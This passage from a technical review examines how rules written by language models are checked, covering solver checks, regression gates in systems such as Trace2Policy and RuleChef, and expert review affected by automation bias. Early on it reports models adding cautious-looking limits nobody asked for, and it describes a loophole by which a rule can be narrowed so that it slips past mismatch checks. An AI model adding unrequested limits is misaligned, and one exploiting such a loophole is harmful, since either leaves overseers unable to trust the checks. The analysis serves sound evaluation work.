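
The remaining variant, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added new limits and a variable that the original rule didn't use. Only the two DeepSeek variants broke the grammar. One of them wrapped its rule in an extra pair of brackets.

All the revisions fit the drives perfectly, but their validity ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, so the drives alone couldn't distinguish sound revisions from poor ones. The explanations couldn't either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the clearest explanation but the least valid rule. Gaaloul and colleagues suggest that a model that changes more also explains more. They also found that models tended to add limits that looked cautious but had no basis in the stated operating conditions, such as changing "above 0" to "between 0 and 8".

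The acceptance conditions also have a loophole. A pass rule makes no prediction when its condition is false, so a model can remove mismatches by narrowing the rule until it hardly ever applies. A rule whose condition is never true would contradict nothing, and it would have no mismatches if drives without a prediction aren't counted as mismatches. A solver could easily reject a rule that can never apply, but not one that applies to a single harmless drive.

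### A rule that treats a smaller gap as safer

The paper illustrates its method with a small example. A pass rule predicts success if the gap to the car ahead is below 5.0 and the speed is above 0. The car fails in a drive with a speed of 8.0 and a gap of 4.2, but passes when the gap is 4.0 and everything else is the same. The model therefore lowers the gap limit from 5.0 to 4.1, which excludes the failed drive and keeps the successful one.

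The revised rule fits both drives, but it predicts success at a gap of 4.0 or 0.5 and makes no prediction at 50. If the units are metres and metres per second, a gap of 4.0 puts the car half a second behind the one in front. The original rule had the same problem. Gaaloul and colleagues say the revision tightens the rule and preserves its intent, but elsewhere they say that such rules express things like a minimum gap.

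Most of the available checks would accept the revised rule. It follows the grammar and has fewer mismatches. It uses the same variables as before, so a test of evidence types would detect no change. Comparing the versions would be reassuring, because the old rule also passed every drive that the new rule passes. The contradiction check would help only if the rule set already contained a fail rule for very small gaps.

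A check on direction could catch the problem. An engineer would specify that increasing only the gap must never change a predicted pass to another result. The solver would then look for two drives that differ only in the gap and break this requirement, and might return gaps of 4.0 and 4.5. Another pass rule may cover the larger gaps, so the check should treat all the pass rules as a group. Alternatively, the engineer could set a minimum gap for each speed and have the solver look for any pass rule that applies below it.

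*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) includes a step like this in its design for driving rules written by a language model. But the reported results cover only the writing of the rules, and the paper leaves solver-based conflict detection to future work.

If larger gaps are safer, a pass at 4.0 conflicts with a failure at 4.2, and no rule that sets only a minimum gap can fit both results. Perhaps something other than the gap caused the failure, or one of the results was a fluke. The method assumes that the simulator's results are correct, but repeating both drives a few times would be an easy way to check for a fluke.

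More simulation might not reveal the danger, though. The experiment only required the car to stay in its lane, which it can do while driving far too close to the car in front. Drives with tiny gaps could all pass and seem to confirm the rule, unless someone first added a requirement about following distance or collisions.

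## Testing a proposed edit on labelled cases

A solver can show which cases an edit would change, but not whether the new answers are better than the old ones. Testing the edit on labelled cases can show this if the labels are correct. The usual method is a regression gate, an automatic test that rejects an edit if results on earlier cases get worse by more than a set amount. The protection this gives depends heavily on the number of cases and on what counts as worse.

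### How Trace2Policy revises its rules

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-writing system with a gate of this kind. The researchers work for SF Express, a Chinese delivery company. When someone disputes who is liable for a damaged parcel, an auditor approves or rejects the appeal and assigns it a category. They recorded two auditors working on 555 cases, and language models turned the recordings into a document of 62 rules.

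The system starts each round of revision by running the rules on a batch of labelled cases, then sorts the errors into three classes. An error is MISSING if no rule covers the case, WRONG if a rule matches but gives the wrong action, and CONFLICT if several rules match and contradict each other. The system groups errors that have the same cause and writes one patch per group, because each extra patch could break something. In one round, two causes produced six errors.

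At first, people did this work, and eight rounds took about 70 hours of expert time. In the automatic version, Claude Opus 4.6 applies the rules, and a second model, Kimi-K2.5, diagnoses the errors and writes the patches. Eight automatic rounds cost $5 to $10.

One of the automatic version's two main safeguards is a validator, which checks that each patch names an existing file and that the passage to be changed occurs there exactly once. If a patch fails, the model gets one more try. In one run, 11 of 35 patches failed at the first attempt. The validator catches misplaced text but doesn't check the content of the new rule.

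Once a round's patches are in place, the software applies a regression gate by rerunning the 15 cases from the previous round. If accuracy on the approve-or-reject decision has fallen by more than 2%, it discards all the new patches. The software also saves the best version so far and returns to it after three rounds without improvement.

### What 15 cases can detect

In a batch of 15 cases, each case accounts for 6.7 percentage points of accuracy, so any drop is at least that large. A 2% tolerance therefore allows no net loss on this batch.

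The test measures only the net change in correct cases, so an edit that breaks one case and repairs another passes. The paper's introduction nevertheless says the gate confirms that a patch doesn't break cases the rules used to get right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that was right before an update and wrong after it, and notes that overall performance may improve while negative flips accumulate.

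Zha and colleagues compared the original rules with the revised rules from three runs, on 139 cases. In one run, the revised rules corrected 15 of the original rules' errors but introduced 13 new ones. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, which on its own would look like a small, harmless gain.

A small batch may also contain none of the cases that an edit breaks. If an edit breaks a share ε of all cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes none of them is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

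| Share of cases the edit breaks | Chance that 15 cases include none | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 2,995 |

An edit that breaks one case in 20 has almost an even chance of causing no errors in a batch of 15. To have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 1% of cases, a test needs about 300 cases. Zha and colleagues closely approximate the number needed as n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the error rate and δ is the accepted chance of missing the error. By their formula, even an error rate of 10% needs 30 cases for the same 95% chance, twice the size of their batch. They acknowledge that batches of 10 to 20 may miss rare errors.

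An edit can pass the gate even when the test includes a case it breaks, because a case it repairs can cancel that out. An edit that breaks 5% of cases and repairs none fails the gate 54% of the time. If it also repairs a different 5%, it fails about 32% of the time.

### From 93.3% to 80.6%

All three automatic runs ended with a best validation accuracy of 93.3% (14 of 15 cases). When Claude Opus 4.6 applied the revised rules to the 139 held-out cases, accuracy averaged 80.6%.

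Most of the gap between 93.3% and 80.6% probably comes from picking the best of several small batches. If the rules were right 80.6% of the time throughout, a batch of 15 would have at least 14 right answers (93.3%) about 18% of the time, and at least one of eight batches would reach that level about 80% of the time. A best score of 93.3% is therefore roughly what luck would produce. The accuracy of the hand-revised rules fell similarly, from 100% in their last round to 77.2% on held-out cases.

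The same model scored 82.7% on the 139 cases when given no rules, so the rule text may have lowered a strong model's accuracy. Approving every appeal would have scored 77.0%.

Even 80.6% may be slightly too high. The paper describes the 139 cases as untouched by any round of revision, but the automatic method's practice cases came from the same 444 records, and the paper's description of that pool excludes only 40 of the 139. If any of the other 99 were used for practice, they were not held out for these runs.

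### The 22-day deployment

The version in daily use was a separate Python program based on the rules. A person edited it every day for 22 days, and no language model took part in the decisions. Zha and colleagues report that the deployment covered 3,349 cases, the combined size of three labelled sets.

| Labelled set | Cases | Accuracy of the program | Accuracy of approving everything | Share of rejections found |
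|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set for tuning the rules | 993 | 79.6% | 74.6% | 39% |
| Set from just before the 22 days | 1,462 | 77.3% | 76.6% | 29% |
| Set from a recent week, which guided some late rules | 894 | 76.8% | 74.6% | 34% |

According to the paper's dates, the first two sets, with 2,455 of the cases, predate the 22 days. The program did better than the language model it replaced, which scored 72.7% on the first set. The middle set is the fairest test because no edit during the 22 days could have targeted its cases. On that set, the program beat approving every case by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The labels may also be biased towards the program, because auditors saw the system's advice before they decided.

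Accuracy is a poor summary of these results. In the middle set, the program caught about 100 of the 342 appeals that auditors rejected, and wrongly rejected nearly 90 others. Approving every appeal would catch none of those 342, so the 0.7-point gain in accuracy understates the program's usefulness. According to a comment in its code, an approval is irreversible, but staff can re-examine a rejection. If so, a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection, but a gate that measures accuracy counts them equally.

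The choice of test cases can also decide whether an edit passes. The program approves any case that its other rules leave open. As an experiment, the researchers removed this default and sent those cases to Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on the tuning set, 2.9 on the second set and 4.3 on the third. A gate that allows a drop of up to 2 points would have accepted the edit on the tuning set and rejected it on either of the others.

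A useful rule can look unimportant for the same reason. The written rules include one for rejecting an appeal that offers no new evidence against an earlier finding, but the Python program lacks it. The researchers report that adding it would gain less than 2 points on the tuning set but about 6 points on the 139 held-out cases.

### Damage that appeared later

Each round of the manual revision used 10 to 20 fresh cases. In round 3, the team added a rule to reject an appeal if the record showed a code for shared liability. Accuracy was 90% in round 4 and fell to 70% in round 5.

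The rule treated the liability code displayed in the company's software as the original one, but the software displays the current code. If a reviewer had just changed the code to "shared" in the appellant's favour, the rule would count this as a reason to reject. In round 6, the team replaced the test with one based on the words reviewers use for their actions, and accuracy returned to 90%.

Rerunning an earlier batch would have exposed the fault only if the batch included a code that someone had changed during the review. The size of the fall in the score is not very informative, because rules that are right 85% of the time will score 70% or less on about one in every 15 batches of 20 cases. The round was valuable because the researchers investigated its errors and found a cause.

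A second example comes from a LegalBench task on hearsay. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that someone offers to prove that what it says is true, so a threat offered only to show that it was made is not hearsay. The researchers wrote rules for recognising hearsay, revised them twice, and tested each version with three models on 64 cases.

The first revision included an instruction that statements about a person's state of mind still count as hearsay. Accuracy on ordinary hearsay rose to 94.7% for all three models, but accuracy on statements offered for some purpose other than their truth fell from 79–93% to 29–57%.

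| Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers | Original rules | First revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hearsay (19 cases) | 14 | 18 |
| Not offered to prove truth (14 cases) | 13 | 8 |
| Other categories (31 cases) | 28 | 30 |
| All 64 cases | 55 | 56 |

A gate based on total accuracy would have accepted this edit for Haiku, whose total rose by one, but rejected it for Claude Opus 4.6, whose total fell from 57 to 55.

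The second revision brought the damaged category back to between 86% and 100%, and average accuracy reached 92.2%. This figure is not a clean test result, because both revisions relied on the 64 test cases. The first drew on Opus's errors among them, as well as on 30 cases the researchers had set aside for finding errors, and the second fixed a problem that the test cases had revealed.

Testing each category separately would have caught the fall, but it also makes the shortage of cases worse, because one case in a category of 14 changes that category's score by about 7 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 1% error rate in each of five categories would take about 1,500 cases.

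### Whether the gate helped

Zha and colleagues conclude that every change to the rules needs a regression gate. Their main evidence is a redesign called v11, in which an experienced practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a decision tree of four rules without testing the result first. Across five models, v11 averaged 66.8% on the 111 validation cases, compared with 78.9% for the hand-revised rules and 70.3% for the models without any rules. One model using v11 found only 2 of the 31 appeals that auditors had rejected.

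This is a good reason to measure a change before accepting it. It is weaker evidence for a 15-case gate, since almost any test of reasonable size would have revealed the problem with v11. Zha and colleagues tested the gate by running the automatic method three times with it and three times without. The table gives average accuracy on the 139 cases.

| | Approve or reject, Haiku 4.5 | Approve or reject, Opus 4.6 | Category, Haiku 4.5 | Category, Opus 4.6 |
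|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gate | 81.3% | 80.3% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| Without the gate | 81.3% | 80.6% | 50.1% | 50.4% |

The gate made no real difference to the approve-or-reject decision and lowered the score on categories by about 5 points, so the researchers switched it off in the configuration they call "deployed". Their headline figure of 80.6% comes from these runs without the gate, although they credit the gate in the main text with the method's success over v11.

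The appendices are inconsistent about which gate was off. According to one, the gate stays on during revision and only an "inference-time gate" is disabled. Another lists the deployed configuration simply as "regression gate off". The paper describes only one gate in detail, and that gate operates during revision, so the second account is more plausible.

One plausible reason this gate didn't help is that it measures only the approve-or-reject decision, so a round that improved the categories could lose all its patches over a single appeal. Another is that the language model applying the rules may give different answers from run to run. If 2% of answers changed in each direction by chance, the gate would discard about one harmless round in five. Three runs per configuration are too few to be conclusive, but the results don't support the claim that this gate is essential.

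### Other acceptance tests

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) found a much larger benefit from testing edits. In its system, a language model writes text patterns that find personal details in court decisions. The system sets aside 20% of its labelled texts and keeps an edit if F1 on those texts doesn't fall or if precision, the share of matches that are right, improves.

Without this test, repeated revision reduced F1 for dates, quantities and reference numbers from 74.2 to 63.2. With it, F1 rose to 83.5. These figures come from single runs, but the difference is far larger than the variation of about 3 points between repeated runs. The number of examples may explain much of the contrast with Trace2Policy. One date pattern alone had 362 matches in the texts set aside.

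Because of the "or" in RuleChef's test, an edit can pass by raising precision even if it lowers F1. Suppose a pattern finds 80 of 100 names and makes 20 false matches, so precision and F1 are both 0.80. An edit that finds only 40 names but makes just two false matches would pass, because it raises precision to 0.95, although F1 falls to 0.56. This preference for precision is deliberate, since the system instructs the model that a missed match "is fixable later". It is an odd preference for removing personal details from a published judgment, because each miss leaves somebody's details in the text.

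RuleChef handles small samples better when it ranks rules against each other, using the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of a rule's true precision. At the usual 95% level, a rule with two correct matches out of two gets 0.34, while one with 95 out of 100 gets 0.89. One pattern for quantities was correct on two out of two matches, but its F1 on the test texts was 5.7 because it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03.

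A person then gave one sentence of feedback on each of three faulty rules, and the model repaired them. F1 for quantities rose to 35.6, but F1 for demographic details, which the feedback didn't cover, fell from 40.4 to 37.7. A gate based only on the three repaired types would have missed this drop.

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises rules that block unsafe actions by AI agents, such as deleting system files. Its software looks for conditions that separate the rules' errors, builds candidate edits from them and accepts the best one if it raises the score. It measures the score on the same labelled examples that the errors came from, so an edit that fits only those examples can pass.

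A variant of AutoSpec without its main method for choosing conditions made the rules worse on new examples of code execution. The unedited rules had an F1 of 0.698 and missed one of 38 unsafe cases, while the edited rules had an F1 of 0.480 and missed 26. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. That is only part of an explanation, because they report the same precision and recall for the edited rules on the examples that guided the edits. For the software to accept those edits, the unedited rules must have done much worse on those examples than on the new ones.

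The full version of AutoSpec did far better, with an F1 of 0.980 for code and 0.933 for household robots. The robot figure is supposed to come from held-out examples, but the reported errors imply 52 unsafe cases, as many as in the whole data set. A separate test on 30% of the examples gave 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, so 0.842 is the safer figure to quote for robots.

*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate test of the four, which Alibaba's system for answering sports questions uses when revising written instructions. The procedure would transfer easily to classification rules. The system proposes an edit only after enough separate failures point to the same problem. A second model reviews the edit, and then the software runs the old and new versions on the same questions. Edits that pass are then tested together on held-out questions, where the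 gain must be larger than the normal variation in scores.

| System | Cases in the test | Condition for accepting an edit | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2Policy | 15 from the previous round | Accuracy falls by no more than 2% | Rare errors, and breaks that repairs cancel out |
| RuleChef | 20% of the labelled texts | F1 does not fall, or precision rises | Large losses of correct matches |
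| AutoSpec | The examples that prompted the edit | The score rises | Overfitting |
| Sports Agent | Held-out questions | The gain exceeds normal variation | Losses on some topics that gains on others outweigh |

Sports Agent has a different standard for clean-ups, which merge or remove instructions. Clean-ups rarely improve the score, so if they had to, the instructions would keep growing. The system instead accepts a clean-up if the score falls by no more than a small tolerance. This is sensible for a single clean-up, but with a tolerance of half a point, ten in a row could each pass and together lower the score by five points. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would prevent this.

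Across 30 versions, the system's score on a fixed set of questions rose from 78.2 to 89.0. The 19th version scored highest, at 89.5, and several versions scored lower than the one before. The developers suggest that fixing one kind of failure can worsen performance on other tasks.

#### Counting repairs and breaks separately

A better gate would list the cases an edit repairs and the cases it breaks, then test whether the difference could be due to chance. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for instructions that AI agents write for themselves. The test ignores cases where both versions are right or both are wrong. If an edit makes no real difference, each remaining case is equally likely to be a repair or a break. An edit with five repairs and three breaks fails, because chance alone would produce at least five repairs in eight cases 36% of the time. An edit with eight repairs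 and no breaks passes, because that would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time.

The test can also give more weight to cases an edit breaks than to cases it fixes, and limit the share of solved cases that an edit may break. Wang and colleagues compared this test with the simple rule of keeping any edit that raises the total score, using four models and five sets of tasks. Accepted edits broke 2.4% to 45.6% of the cases already solved under the simple rule, compared with 0% to 5.1% under the new test. The new test also led to higher final scores in all 20 comparisons.

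It does need more cases. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a similar test that works like a bet. The stake starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by 1.5 for each repair and by 0.5 for each break. It accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which limits the chance of accepting a useless edit to 5%. Seven repairs in a row bring the stake to 17.1 and an eighth to 25.6, so no edit can pass with fewer than eight repairs.

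A batch of 15 cases at 80% accuracy contains only three errors. No edit could make the eight repairs this test requires, so every edit would fail. An edit that repairs 2% of cases would need about 400 cases to produce eight repairs, even if it broke nothing. A correct exception for a very rare disease might therefore never pass. A guideline or an expert has to justify such an edit, and the labelled cases can only show that it does no obvious harm elsewhere.

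### Accuracy and the right kind of evidence

A gate compares answers with labels, so it can accept a rule that reaches the right answers from the wrong evidence. For example, the rule that treats high sequencing quality as a sign of disease would pass a test on records from the hospital it came from, and adding more of those records would only make the result look more certain.

Some of Trace2Policy's most useful discoveries raise a similar doubt. Zha and colleagues found that a reviewer's comment starting with "C:" means the reviewer is reassigning liability, which amounts to approving the appeal. A rule that looks for this prefix will often agree with the final decision because the prefix reflects a decision, but it isn't independent evidence of who damaged the parcel. The repair in round 6 also relied on reviewers' words. Such rules are reasonable for working out what a reviewer has already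 decided, but they would be little help to a reviewer who has yet to decide. Their high accuracy in the first situation wouldn't reveal the problem in the second. Labelling the variable with a phrase such as "another reviewer's decision" would make the difference clear.

A language model may classify a case correctly without relying on the rule it was given. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, then deleted, swapped or reversed the governing rule. The verdicts often stayed the same. General-purpose models were still 90–92% accurate, largely because many cases were easy enough to decide without the rule. On cases where deleting the rule did change a correct answer, the models followed the rule closely. An edit that reverses a rule's meaning could therefore pass a test set full of easy cases.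 Rerunning the cases with the rule deleted would show which of them test the rule.

Rules compiled into code don't have this problem, but the patterns behind them can still fail on new cases. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used a language model to look for unexpected relationships in prediction models trained on data from a clinical trial. Only about one in nine of these relationships held in later patients. Among those that passed a check against the training data, the share was a third.

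## What expert reviewers catch and miss

After a rule passes the automatic checks and a test on labelled cases, a person still has to decide whether it makes sense. If a model lowers a blood-pressure threshold, software can list the patients the rule would newly flag, but a clinician has to decide whether finding two more sick patients is worth fifty false alarms. Reviewers also judge whether a rule's mechanism is plausible. A geneticist would reject a rule that treats high sequencing quality as a sign of disease, because the quality of a reading can't cause disease.

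Telling a real exception from a mislabelled case takes more specific knowledge. In the parcel-liability project, Zha and colleagues discovered late in the manual revision that headquarters sometimes acts on an appeal without granting what the appellant asked for. A rule that counts any action as acceptance misclassifies those appeals, and no document explained the difference. Even experts can't settle every case, and the researchers attributed about 40% of the errors left in their hand-revised rules to ambiguous labels.

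A language model can assess all of these points, but if a similar model wrote the rule, the assessment may rest on the same false information, and someone still has to decide whether to trust it.

### A rule that a radiologist called risky

In their mammogram study, *Consistent and complete data and "expert" mining in medicine*, Kovalerchuck, Vitaev and Ruiz (2001) compared rules that software had found in patient data with those of an experienced radiologist. They wanted a diagnostic system whose rules contradicted neither the radiologist's rules nor a database of cases that pathologists had confirmed.

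*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) reviews the results, in which the software's 18 most reliable rules were 96.6% accurate on 156 cases. The test classified each case using rules found in the others. To get the radiologist's rules, the researchers asked about combinations of 11 yes-or-no features. Asking about every combination for two decisions, whether to do a biopsy and whether to suspect cancer, would have taken 4,096 questions. But they assumed that an extra warning sign never makes a case less suspicious, so one answer often settled many other combinations. *Consistent knowledge discovery in medical diagnosis* (Kovalerchuk, Vityaev and Ruiz, 2000) describes how the method chooses each question based on earlier answers. Fewer than 40 questions were enough, and the session took less than an hour.

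One statistically significant rule from the software linked the density and volume of calcifications (small calcium deposits) to cancer. The radiologist's closest rule also required the calcifications to have an irregular shape. The radiologist considered the software's rule risky to use without further evidence.

This objection could not have come from a significance test, which only measures whether a pattern is likely to be an accident of the sample. Still, the review doesn't establish that the radiologist was right, because it covers only one radiologist's judgement and reports no comparison of the rule with and without the shape condition.

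The radiologist's own rules were incomplete too. They matched the radiologist's diagnoses in only 18 of 30 cases, and the other 12 depended on features outside the list of 11. A reviewer asked only whether a rule looks right may never mention such features, so a review form should also ask what else the reviewer would want to know.

Some faults in the software's rules could be found without a radiologist. A later visual comparison showed a region where the rules would have classified some cancers as benign, even though cases with the same or fewer warning signs were cancerous. A solver could find this kind of fault with the same check on direction that would catch the driving rule about smaller gaps.

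### What an acceptance rate means

*A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (Paukstys, 2026) describes a much larger review by a single person. The rules are for a bedside monitor that uses radar, WiFi signals and sound to detect events such as seizures at night without touching the patient. Four language models read the documentation of 68 public datasets and proposed 695 rules, which software merged into 436 "rule shapes". One shape matches a short period of stillness after a burst of movement.

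One curator judged all 436 rules on five points: whether each rule was distinct from the others, had support in the literature, used a sensor that the device has, had a sensible threshold, and worked without learning a patient's habits over several nights. Problems found in the project included invented citations, drifting thresholds, and rules that models had wrongly labelled as ready to build. Software separately flagged 51 thresholds as implausible and also enforces the requirements on sensors and patients' habits. The curator was therefore most needed to judge the support in the literature and the thresholds that looked plausible.

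Ninety-four rule shapes counted as ready to build and test. Another 100 went into a category for clinicians to review, so the curator did not make the final decision on rules with serious clinical consequences. Paukstys accepts that one reviewer is enough for sorting engineering ideas but not for establishing clinical truth. The paper doesn't report how many failures of each kind there were or how many the curator caught, so readers can't calculate a detection rate.

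A second AI check flagged about half of 50 retained records as needing a feasibility test or a clearer classification. However, 342 of the 436 rule shapes had already gone into categories other than "ready to build", so many of these flags may agree with the curator rather than reveal problems the curator missed.

The paper also reports that agreement between the models did not predict which rules survived the removal of duplicates. This step kept 93.0% of the rules that all four models proposed and 94.9% of those that only one proposed. The curator judged the rules later, so these figures don't show whether a rule that all four models agree on is more likely to be right.

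Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) report an acceptance rate in *From Confusion to Clarity*. Their system at Amazon classifies text, including product listings, which it sorts into 351 types. A language model writes rules for telling similar categories apart, based on its own mistakes on labelled examples. "Women's Western Wear" and "Women's Ethnic Wear", for instance, are hard to separate without knowing how a particular catalogue defines them.

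The three authors each reviewed the same 50 rules, sampled from the 455 for product listings. They had to reject any rule that was incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful, and on average they accepted 87.3% (131 of 150 judgements). The paper doesn't report how often the authors agreed, so the 19 rejections could have fallen on anywhere from seven to 19 rules. All three had helped to build the system. While judging a rule, they could also see the model's reasoning about some of the examples behind it, which may have made the rule more persuasive.

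An acceptance rate depends on both how many rules are faulty and how many of those the reviewers catch. If about one rule in eight was faulty and the authors caught every one, they would have accepted 87.3%. If a quarter were faulty and the authors missed half of those, they would have accepted 87.5%. Telling these two situations apart requires planting rules with known faults, which neither Gupta and colleagues nor Paukstys did.

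The study is still useful because it shows how little we can learn about individual rules from a good overall score. For each product, the system gives the model about 28 rules on average. At the authors' rejection rate, three or four of those would be rejected. Yet adding the rules raised F1 for the most detailed product categories from 74.2 to 76.7. Gupta and colleagues recommend that experts in the field approve the rules before any high-stakes use.

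### Automation bias

Reviewers may approve a bad rule because a machine proposed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag.

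A clinician who approves an invented creatinine cut-off makes an error of commission. Omissions may be the greater danger in rule review, because a missing exception gives the reviewer no text to object to. In the home-monitoring study, most models wrote far fewer triage rules than the clinicians had. Each rule could look sensible to a reviewer while several rare emergencies had no rule.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, measured how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI estimate and could then change their own. The key threshold was 25%, and in 67 of 560 assessments the experts moved to the AI's side of it. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these assessments and introduced one in the other 38.

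The 38 reversals are about 7% of all the assessments. But that total includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the risk when a correct expert receives wrong advice must be higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The remaining sample was too small for the researchers to go beyond descriptive statistics.

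Explanations do little to protect reviewers from AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. This is a concern for methods such as Medical Heuristic Learning, which require the model to write a medical reason beside every branch. In the driving-rule study, the model with the clearest explanations also wrote the least valid rule.

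The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many review tools let reviewers approve a suggestion with one click but require a written justification to reject it. Rejecting should probably take less effort than approving.

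Experts may be less vulnerable than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence of automation bias was much weaker.

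Reviewing rules doesn't clearly belong to either group. A radiologist is an expert on mammograms but may rarely judge an if-then condition that will apply to thousands of them. The experiments above all tested people on individual answers, so they can't show how often experts approve faulty rules.

### When a reviewer's answer becomes the label

Automation bias can also distort the labels used to test a rule. At SF Express, auditors saw the system's recommendation before they decided. Zha and colleagues then used the auditors' decisions as the correct answers. They warn that this could have inflated their reported accuracy by an unknown amount, and call it the most important caveat for anyone who evaluates a system in the same way.

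Even a mild bias could matter. Suppose a program is right 75% of the time and auditors accept one in ten of its wrong answers. Its measured accuracy would then be 77.5%. On the fairest test set, the SF Express program's lead over approving every appeal was smaller than that 2.5-point gain. The effect on that set is uncertain, though, because the auditors had presumably seen advice from an earlier version of the program, which would favour the later version only where the two agreed.

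The bias would also carry over into later revisions. The system starts a new round when at least five errors seem to have the same cause, but it doesn't count errors that an auditor has accepted. The rule behind those errors could therefore stay in place as long as auditors keep accepting them.

Zha and colleagues suggest that auditors could gradually stop reviewing cases where the system is confident and usually agrees with them. But if auditors agree partly because they have seen the system's answer, this would end human review in cases where it has already failed as a check. The system's confidence also does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the 139 held-out cases, it was highly confident in 70% of its right answers and 64% of its wrong ones.

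### Blind labels, second reviewers and planted faults

The obvious remedy is to hide the system's answer until the reviewer has decided. Zha and colleagues propose doing this for a sample of appeals, which would show how much seeing the answer changes auditors' decisions.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used blind review to check MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts for the test's labels, and scripts had calculated the scores from them. Some of the mistakes in the labels came from the scripts, one of which counted the same value twice when calculating the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

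The researchers had a newer model recalculate the scores without seeing the original labels. They then picked 50 cases on which the old and new labels differed greatly, and gave physicians only the patient's notes and the question. The physicians' answers matched the original labels in 10 cases and the new ones in 37. The researchers had chosen the most doubtful cases, so the physicians' 80% disagreement with the original labels doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. They estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate.

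In a separate, unblinded review from the same project, a physician read seven of the original labels alongside an AI system's criticism of each, and agreed with the criticism every time. The difference between this and the 74% match in the blind review is weak evidence of automation bias, because the physician chose the seven cases and was answering a different question. Even if the AI's criticisms were right only 74% of the time, there would be about a 12% chance that all seven were right.

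Reviewers could also write down their own rule before seeing the model's. A clinician, for example, could record a cut-off and the main exceptions, then explain any difference from the model's version. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance. The mammogram researchers did something similar when they built the radiologist's rules from answers about combinations of features, which took less than an hour.

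Seeing the AI's answer first isn't always harmful, though. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

A second reviewer should catch some of what the first one misses. If each misses 30% of faulty rules and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% will get past both. But two colleagues who trained at the same hospital and read the same persuasive explanation will tend to miss the same faults. Ye and colleagues had only one physician per case, and say that several clinicians from different institutions would have been better. They also warn that their five AI agents shared one model, so a majority vote could not correct a misunderstanding the agents had in common.

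An organisation could measure what reviewers miss by planting 20 faulty rules among 80 sound ones, without telling the reviewers which are which. The faults should resemble real ones, such as a missing exception, a threshold from a different disease or a citation to the neighbouring clause. The number of sound rules rejected would show whether reviewers were catching faults merely by being strict. The result would be rough, since catching 16 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 58% to 92%, but none of the review studies here provides even a rough figure. The organisation would also need a reliable way to remove the planted rules afterwards, in case a reviewer approves one.

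### How Meta and Agent Gym organise approval

In June 2026, Meta described a system that classifies data fields so that the right privacy controls apply to them. A field called "age" could hold a person's age, which needs protection, or how long a computer keeps a temporary file. Fixed rules decide about 85% of requests, and a language model handles the rest. The system looks for stable patterns in the labelled data and proposes them as new rules.

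A simple pattern can become a candidate rule after as few as two examples, so the later tests are important. The software tries each candidate on held-back labelled fields, then runs it in "shadow mode", which records what the rule would do to realistic traffic without applying it. A person must approve any rule that could change how sensitive data is protected.

People also review individual classifications when the system's confidence is low, a rare sensitive category is involved, removing one weak piece of evidence changes the answer, or three AI judges disagree. The judges all use the same model with different instructions, so if that model misapplies a category, they may all give the same wrong answer without triggering a review.

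Meta gives one example of a bad rule that its process caught. The rule was broad and increased the share of fields the system could classify automatically, but in shadow mode the system found fewer of the fields in one sensitive category. The team narrowed the rule before it went live. Measuring that category separately revealed the fault, and the account doesn't say that a reviewer spotted it by reading the rule.

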